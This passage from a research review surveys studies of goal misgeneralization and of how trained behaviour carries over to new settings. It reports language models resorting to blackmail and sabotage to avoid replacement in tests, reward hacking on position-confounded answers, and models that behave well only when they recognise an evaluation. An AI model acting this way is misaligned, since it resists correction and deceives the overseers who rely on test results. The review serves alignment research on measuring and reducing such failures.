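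The same paper offers an answer to Ngo and colleagues' argument. A more capable system can also be a more capable adversary, which should be better at finding the rare levels where a policy has the wrong goal. Correction of the goal could then improve along with the policy's skill, provided that people can still recognize the right outcome in those levels.

### Agents with several goals at once

These methods mostly treat the agent as having one proxy goal to replace, but the agents that Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) trained generally pursued a mixture of possible goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, they used a simple environment where an explicit input could specify some goals but not others. The agents' choice between goals was "often inexplicable". Dorn and colleagues suggest that small features of the environment may act like a hidden instruction that selects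 the goal.

Suppose a mouse goes to the cheese in 70 mazes and to the corner in 30. It may choose at random, or it may go to the corner whenever the first junction leads that way. Neither the average reward nor a count of outcomes can distinguish these cases. The difference matters for fixing the behavior, because in the second case the mouse needs practice in a particular kind of maze, which someone would first have to identify. The blind spots in the regret experiments may be failures of this second kind, since the same mouse found the cheese in some positions and missed it in others.

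The second theorem on regret still holds when an agent has mixed goals, because it limits the loss whatever the agent pursues. Mixed goals are a bigger problem for an evaluator who tests one suspected proxy, finds that the agent does not follow it, and concludes that the agent has the intended goal.

More recent work suggests that the mixtures are at least partly predictable. Brown and Young trained some of their maze agents on one object and then on another. The features an agent learned to value in the first stage still influenced its choices after the second, even when the second object had none of them. If the two objects shared a feature, such as being red, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one.

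A simple model of how these preferences change during training uses 57 parameters for all 298 agents. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences.

ACE and the language-model method both retrain an agent that has already learned a proxy. If preferences persist in CoinRun as they did in these mazes, the agent retrained with ACE may have missed some coins because it still tended to run right. Armstrong and colleagues could check this by placing coins to the left of the agent's starting point and counting how often it turns back.

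## Language models: testing goals separately from skills, 2025 to 2026

The Gopher and InstructGPT examples of 2022 used models trained for other purposes. In 2026, several groups trained language models specifically to study how behaviour generalizes, so they knew what the new training did and did not cover. Most of these groups describe their subject as out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization, but only some of them also measured what the model could still do after the distribution shift.

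| Experiment | Training | Shift | Main score | Other evidence about skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Multiple-choice mathematics** | The correct answer is always option A | Shuffled answer positions | Accuracy | Whether the written reasoning reaches the answer |
| **Labelled questions** | Questions with one label | The same questions with another label | Accuracy | Accuracy under the training label |
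| **Character traits** | Examples of one trait | Questions about other traits | Ratings of each trait | A filter for uninformative answers |
| **Ethical dilemmas** | Dilemmas like the test, or advice to users | Broader audits | Rate of harmful actions | Transcripts of the model's reasoning |
| **Ten alignment failures** | Methods chosen by AI agents | Unseen benchmarks | Share of possible improvement achieved | Three general ability tests |

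### When the correct answer is always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a very close equivalent of CoinRun for language models. They turned school mathematics problems into questions with four options. One copy of each model trained with the correct option in shuffled positions, and a second copy trained on the same 1,266 questions with the correct option always at A. Every reward was correct, but the second copy could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A. The test used 135 new questions with shuffled positions.

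The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option. The reward depended only on the format and the chosen option, so the reasoning provided a second measurement. Mishra and colleagues call a response "decoupled" when its reasoning reaches the correct answer but the model selects a wrong option. They counted these responses by comparing the last number in the reasoning with the correct one and, separately, by using another language model to judge the reasoning.

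| Model and training | Accuracy | Chose A | Decoupled, by last number | Decoupled, by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-1.5B, shuffled** | 67% | 33% | 0.2% | 11% |
| **Qwen2.5-1.5B, always A** | 26% | 99% | 29% | 43% |
| **Llama 3.1-8B, shuffled** | 82% | 26% | 0.5% | 2% |
| **Llama 3.1-8B, always A** | 31% | 94% | 16% | 29% |

Both models' accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from guessing, but accuracy alone can overstate how much mathematical skill they lost. The share of responses with sound reasoning can be no higher than accuracy plus the decoupling rate, which is the share with sound reasoning but a wrong answer. By the judge's count, that limit is 69% for the smaller model, so it may have kept nearly all its skill. For Llama, the limit is 60%, well below the 82% accuracy of the copy trained on shuffled answers. Llama therefore seems to have lost some skill as well as learned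 to prefer A, unless the judge missed a lot of sound reasoning.

The two counts can differ widely: Qwen2.5-3B showed decoupling in 19% of responses by the number check and 66% by the judge. If the model always chose A, it would get about 75% of the questions wrong, and its reasoning would have been sound in roughly a quarter of those errors by the number check and almost nine-tenths by the judge. Both measures of competence still need checking. The number check may miss traces that solve the problem and then mention the number beside option A. The judge may overcount, since it also found decoupling in 31% of responses from a small Gemma model trained on shuffled answers.

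A low decoupling rate can also have different causes. Qwen2.5-14B had a rate of only 5% by the judge's count because it mostly kept choosing the correct option. A model with very little mathematical skill would also have a low rate, because it would rarely reach a correct answer to contradict. The rate is therefore informative only alongside accuracy and the share of A answers.

Mishra and colleagues then tested the models outside mathematics. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and formal logic, the smaller Qwen model answered A an average of 77% of the time after training on A, compared with 27% after shuffled training. They also gave it a choice between a harmful option and honest work, 50 times with the harmful option at A and 50 times with it at B. It chose the harmful option 84% of the time in the first arrangement and never in the second. If the harmful option had always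 been at A, the model's preference for that letter would have looked like a preference for harm.

Finally, they gave the models 200 more training steps with shuffled answers, which is close to the light tuning described in DeepMind's 2022 definition. Qwen2.5-3B's decoupling rate fell to about zero, but two of the three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A on about 84% of the non-mathematical questions. Good results on the original task would have hidden what remained of the rule. Like the CoinRun agent's "keep moving right", "choose A" may not be a goal at all, since a single fixed response describes it completely.

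### The same question under two labels

Reading a model's reasoning is one way to look for a skill that its answers do not show. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) used a simpler check, asking the same questions with either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front.

Researchers first fine-tuned a small Gemma model on a mixture of two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. The model behaved as each character about half the time and began every answer with the character's name, which showed which one was active. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on label A questions only, rewarding correct answers. After this training, the model behaved as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63%, close to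 the original model's 65%, while its accuracy under label B fell from 40% to zero.

The label A results show that the model could answer the questions, but an evaluator who saw only the label B results would conclude that it could not. Barzdukas and colleagues found the same basic pattern in another version, where the unhelpful character gives the letter after the correct one instead of refusing. Choosing that letter requires knowing the correct answer.

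A small model explains why training selects a character. Let $w_i$ be the probability of using policy $i$, $r_i$ its average reward in training, and $\bar R=\sum_j w_j r_j$ the overall average. If the probabilities come from adjustable scores $\eta_i$ through the usual softmax formula, gradient ascent changes each score at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar R)$$

Training lowers the scores of policies with below-average reward. If two policies tie for the highest reward, both scores rise, but the score of the more probable policy rises faster. Suppose a model initially pursues a proxy goal 50% of the time and the intended goal 30% of the time, and the other 20% of its behaviour earns less. If the two goals earn the same reward, training still raises the ratio of proxy to intended behaviour above 50 to 30.

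This is relevant to goal misgeneralization because an initial preference can grow without any evidence for it. But the calculation holds the policies fixed, and the researchers deliberately put both characters into the model. Their experiment shows that reward on one set of questions can suppress a skill on another, but it does not estimate how often ordinary training does this.

### A correct goal and poor follow-through

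*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studied a shift in the conversation instead of the training data. Language-model agents were told to manage a simulated stock portfolio for maximum profit, but also received messages urging them to favour low-emission companies. Most of the models, which date from 2025 or earlier, resisted the pressure. The researchers then let an older model, GPT-4o-mini, drift from the goal for 30 steps before another model took over its conversation.

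Several models continued the drift. Others, including a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting, generally identified the correct goal but did not pursue it effectively. In a related test, models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they already held. This resembles the case of the hospital robot that sets off for the new laboratory and gets stuck, which Langosco and colleagues did not list separately.

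The drift score would not distinguish these cases:

$$GD=0.5-0.5\left(\frac{\text{money in right stocks}-\text{money in wrong stocks}}{\text{total budget}}\right)$$

An agent that splits its budget equally between the two kinds of stock scores 0.5, as does one that buys nothing when it should invest. Menon and colleagues distinguished the two by reading what the agents wrote and did. They also found that some models drifted less when told more clearly to use the whole budget, including stocks already held, so part of the apparent failure may have been uncertainty about the task.

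### Training one trait and rating the others

What counts as skill is less obvious for personality-like traits. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) chose 24 traits, including cooperation, spitefulness and power-seeking. They raised one trait at a time in three models and measured what happened to the others. They raised each trait with an instruction, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, or reinforcement learning that used a judge's rating as the reward.

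Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 100. The change in trait $B$ after raising trait $A$, which they call spillover, is

$$S(A\to B)=z_B(\text{after raising }A)-z_B(\text{before})$$

$z_B$ is the average of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ over the questions, divided by the standard deviation for that trait, where $q=(s+0.5)/101$ and $s$ is the rating. The logarithm stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90 to 99 counts about as much as a rise from 50 to 90.

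Among successful runs, the typical change in other traits was about a quarter of the change in the intended one. Fine-tuning for some harmless-sounding traits also increased worrying ones. Fine-tuning for cooperation increased compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations and punitiveness by 0.62, while fine-tuning for virtue ethics increased spitefulness by 0.56. A plausible explanation for the cooperation result, similar to that for the InstructGPT example, is that fifty demonstrations of helpful cooperation may not show whether the model should cooperate with someone who wants to do harm.

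Before rating a trait, the judge checks whether an answer contains any evidence about it, and the researchers discard answers that do not. This keeps irrelevant text from looking like a change in character, but it can also hide a loss of competence. A model that answers every question relevantly could have the same trait score as one that answers half of them with nonsense. The proportion of discarded answers would be a rough separate measure of competence.

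Hunter and colleagues also asked what predicts spillover from fine-tuning. The best predictor was the spillover from the same fine-tuning on other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71, followed by the effect of instructing the model to show the trait, at 0.58. The correlation for reinforcement learning on the same traits was only 0.42, so two methods that aim at the same behaviour can have rather different side effects. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 had a correlation of about 0.35. The models were poor at predicting their own changes, getting the direction right 60% of the time.

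Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, obtained better forecasts by having one model inspect the training data and combining its ratings with past failure rates. On models and datasets the forecaster had not seen, about 80% of the time it gave a higher forecast to a case where a failure emerged than to one where it did not. Removing the suspicious examples from a real dataset usually made models choose fewer misaligned answers on multiple-choice tests, but had little clear benefit in open-ended conversations.

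### Training on cases like the test

In 2025, Anthropic tested language models in fictional situations where they could protect themselves or their assigned goals by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to reduce this behaviour. They considered three possible causes. Training might have rewarded the behaviour by mistake, the behaviour might have generalized from some other part of training, or safety training might not have covered such situations, leaving the model to fall back on habits learned in pretraining. They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 had consisted of ordinary conversations, while the test required the model to use tools on its own.

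This is a distribution shift in the usual sense. The obvious remedy was to generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and train the model on responses that avoided the unethical option. The test averaged results across blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Approximate amount of text | Harmful actions in the test |
|---|---|---|
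| **None** | – | 22% |
| **Similar dilemmas, ordinary good responses** | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| **Similar dilemmas, responses that discuss values** | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| **The same, with more examples** | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| **Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas** | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Training on either of the last two datasets nearly eliminated harmful actions in the test. But in separate automated audits, training on dilemmas similar to the test did not reduce misaligned behaviour, and the small advice dataset gave the best overall result. The advice dataset differs much more from the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice.

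A good result on the blackmail test was evidence of generalization for the model trained on advice, because the scenario was still outside its training distribution. The same result was weaker evidence for the model trained on thousands of similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on scenarios similar to the test can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

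The quality of the responses also mattered. The rate of harmful actions was 19% instead of about 1% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave. The researchers believe that explaining why an action is right generalizes better than just demonstrating it, but they do not fully understand why their methods work.

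A low rate of harmful actions does not by itself show that a model has better goals, because a model too confused to find the compromising email would not blackmail anyone either. One published transcript suggests that a model trained on advice did understand how to blackmail an engineer. The model notices that it could use his affair as leverage, considers several other options and decides to accept its replacement. Checking every transcript for this understanding would show how often the model had it, just as one can check whether the CoinRun agent could have jumped to the coin.

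Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests and audits cover a limited set of situations and cannot rule out others in which Claude would take harmful actions on its own. They also leave open whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable.

### What earlier training leaves behind

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended behaviour before the usual alignment training. Models given the same alignment training could then learn different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on.

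Brown and Young offer a way to calculate such effects, though only for their maze agents. They assign a value to each object feature, such as "red" or "cross". Training on an object raises its total value to a target level, and in the simplest version, the object's features share the increase equally.

Suppose the target is 4 and all values start at 0. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. If the agent then trains on a red ring, "red" already contributes 2, so "red" and "ring" each gain 1 to make up the remaining 2. The final values are 3 for red, 2 for cross and 1 for ring. An agent that trained only on the red ring would value red and ring at 2 each. The real agents' early preferences likewise persisted and limited what they learned later.

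If this agent places no value on blue and meets a blue cross and a blue ring, it should prefer the cross, even though its latest training was on a ring. The probability of each outcome is proportional to $e$ raised to that outcome's value, and reaching neither object has a value of 0. The probabilities are therefore about 67% for the cross, 24% for the ring and 9% for neither.

The real tests recorded the same three outcomes. Each agent played 100 mazes with each of 276 pairs of objects, and a run ended as "neither" after 200 steps. These outcomes are more informative than an average reward, but a "neither" is ambiguous because the agent may not have been pursuing either object, or it may have got lost. The formula always attributes "neither" to low values, although putting the agent's training object in the same maze could measure skill separately.

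Brown and Young hope to extend the method to language models. They trained each agent in one or two stages, with one random seed, on objects with two obvious features, so for now their work is a precise account of a much simpler case than language models.

### Alignment as passing requirements nobody trained on

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, propose treating the whole alignment problem as a question about generalization. They reason that designers can rarely write down everything they want as one training objective, but can more easily write many specific requirements, train on some and test on others.

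Each requirement has three parts. A loss function $\ell$ measures how badly the system does, a distribution $\mathcal D$ supplies the situations, and a threshold $\tau$ gives the largest acceptable average loss. They call this triple a proxy, but it is a test to pass, not a proxy goal that a system might learn. If $\mathcal T$ is the distribution from which the requirements come, the aim is to find a system $h$ with a low probability of failing one:

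$$\Pr_{(\ell,\mathcal D,\tau)\sim\mathcal T}\Big[\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}[\ell(h,x)]>\tau\Big]$$

The thresholds prevent strength in one area from hiding weakness in another. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a self-driving car that learns to imitate people. The car can improve its average score by predicting ordinary driving more accurately, even while it gets worse at avoiding rare hazards. A separate threshold for hazards prevents better ordinary driving from making up for a collision.

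They define the "mis-alignment gap" as the difference between a system's violations over the whole distribution of requirements and its violations over the training requirements:

$$G(h)=R(h;\mathcal T)-R(h;\mathcal T_{\text{tr}})$$

Here $R$ is the average squared amount by which the system exceeds its thresholds. A small gap is reassuring only if the system also does well on the training requirements, since a system that fails everything equally has no gap.

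Their simplest guarantee covers a system that passes every new requirement in a random sample. Suppose more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all requirements would show a violation larger than a margin $\gamma$. With enough examples per requirement, each random draw has at least an $\varepsilon/2$ chance of revealing one, so the chance of passing all $n$ tests is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon/2)^n\le e^{-n\varepsilon/2}$$

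For $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\gamma=0.1$ on a loss scale from 0 to 1, and a 5% risk of wrongly accepting a bad system, the test needs 600 requirements with 35 examples each. The guarantee does not depend on the neural network's size or how it was trained, but developers have to finalize the system before the test. If they use the results to choose or improve it, they need new requirements.

The guarantee does not rule out a wrong goal that affects behaviour only in situations that no requirement covers. Suppose the hospital tests its robot on 600 requirements about speed, obstacles, patients and trolleys, and the laboratory is behind the green door in all of them. A robot that seeks the laboratory and one that seeks the green door would behave identically and pass the same tests, even with six million such requirements.

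If 5% of the possible requirements involve a moved laboratory, about 30 of the 600 will, and the test will almost certainly expose the wrong goal. If only one in 10,000 does, there is a 94% chance that none of the 600 will. The guarantee still holds, because the robot fails far fewer than 1% of the requirements, but those failures may be the ones the hospital cares about most. Minimax regret has a similar limitation, since its adversary can use only levels it can build.

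Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge this limit. Their guarantees apply only to the chosen distribution, and they leave open how to make that distribution represent human intentions. They suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and search for missing ones, but warn that the agent might share the blind spots of the system it tests. They also leave open how many training requirements a system needs before it generalizes to others. Their optimization method guarantees success only on the training requirements, and only if one system can satisfy them all by some margin and the learning algorithm works well enough.

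The notation allows one possible way around the limitation. The loss $\ell(h,x)$ takes the system itself as an input, so a requirement need not depend only on behaviour. Researchers could, for example, check the robot's internals for a representation of the green door. If they could identify that representation reliably, the test might distinguish the two robots before anyone moves the laboratory.

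The framework does not separate goals from skills by default. A robot stuck on a glossy floor and a robot that delivers to the store both fail the delivery requirement. Designers could add a requirement that only the stuck robot fails, such as "reach some room without a collision". The list of passed and failed requirements would then distinguish the robots, but the overall probability of failure might not.

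### How to choose a held-out alignment test

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had to choose such tests. They had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, jailbreaks and power seeking. For each failure, the agents saw scores on three to five benchmarks but never learned that another benchmark was held out.

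The held-out benchmark had to involve the same mechanism as the visible benchmarks, but with examples from a different distribution. For deception, the visible benchmark tests whether a model lies under pressure. For the held-out benchmark, Chen and colleagues used another set of situations in which the model has an incentive to deceive. A test of whether the model follows instructions to lie would not qualify, because they regard that as a different mechanism.

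Under these conditions, a method that fails the held-out test probably does so because its effect did not carry over to new situations, not because the test measured an unrelated problem. For all ten failures, the highest-ranked method improved on the untrained model in the held-out test. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

But somebody has to decide in advance what the mechanism is. A method would pass if it stopped a model from lying under pressure but had no effect on lies it is instructed to tell. The held-out tests may also be similar to the visible benchmarks. The test for power seeking uses new games from one visible benchmark, and the test for privacy uses a separate legal section of a visible benchmark. A model could pass the power-seeking test by learning to behave well in text adventures, while remaining just as inclined to seek power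 elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues therefore added Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents a new scenario and talks to the model under test. They had used the held-out scores to choose which methods to audit, so Petri was the more independent final test. The chosen methods also did better than the untrained models in almost all the audits. However, the instructions for each audit still name the same mechanism, and no benchmark covers failures that nobody has described.

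This study addresses skill more explicitly than most of the other studies. It rejected any benchmark on which the untrained model scored close to zero, because the model might lack the necessary ability rather than the right behaviour. It also tested every trained model on general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, and disqualified any method that clearly reduced one of these scores.

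The check for lost ability was fairly loose. With 200 questions and a score around 70%, the 95% confidence interval extends more than six percentage points in each direction, so two intervals can still overlap after a drop of about 12 points. The instruction-following score fell for all ten reported methods. The methods against prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy violations and hallucination all passed the check despite drops of 9.5 to 12 points.

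Testing goals separately from skills matters especially for prompt injection, where a model obeys an instruction hidden in a document it is processing. A model that has become worse at following instructions in general may also obey fewer hidden ones. A benchmark would record this as an improvement in safety, though part of it could be a loss of skill. A better test would put a legitimate instruction and a hidden one in the same task and count how often the model follows only the legitimate one.

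### When the model can recognize a test

All of these tests assume that the evaluator can draw examples from the new setting or something sufficiently like it. That is reasonable in CoinRun, where researchers can move the coin. It is less reasonable if a language model can tell a test from real use, because the shift that matters is then the one from testing to real use, which no test includes.

Suppose a model would take a harmful action in 5% of certain real tasks but behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. If it recognizes a share $a$ of tests, the expected rate of harm in the evaluation is

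$$(1-a)\times 5\%$$

If a model recognizes 99% of tests, the measured rate of harmful actions is 0.05%, or one in 2,000 tests. A larger sample makes this estimate more precise but does not bring it closer to 5%. More realistic tests can help by reducing $a$, the share of tests the model recognizes, but the evaluator usually does not know $a$.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to be 0% misaligned in Anthropic's misalignment tests, but had realized that it was being tested. Anthropic had trained this model on dilemmas resembling its blackmail test. Such training might teach a model to recognize the style of the scenarios as well as the right response to them, although neither the talk nor the account of the training establishes that this happened.

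Researchers have some partial safeguards. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose original training predated Anthropic's publication of the blackmail scenario, so that training could not have included it. When Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they rejected methods that made the model more aware of evaluations. They also rejected methods that made it refuse harmless requests more often, since a model that refuses everything can look very safe. These checks are useful only as far as researchers can detect awareness.

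Barzdukas and colleagues built two further models that show how training can fail to carry over to the untested setting. One has six labels, and training on any three makes it refuse under the other three, as if it had learned more precisely which tasks belong to training. The other receives a year with each question. Training on questions labelled 2025 improves its answers for that year, but it still performs poorly on questions labelled 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 does not help with 2027.

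The year example is a problem for the proposal to keep training a model on real tasks as they arrive. Each update would improve the model on tasks developers already have but leave its behaviour on the next year's tasks unchanged. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built this pattern into their model and do not expect natural failures to be so clear-cut. Developers could still test for it by changing only the date in otherwise identical tasks. Testing would be harder if the model also used recent news or new software to judge the date, because nobody can collect those cues in advance.
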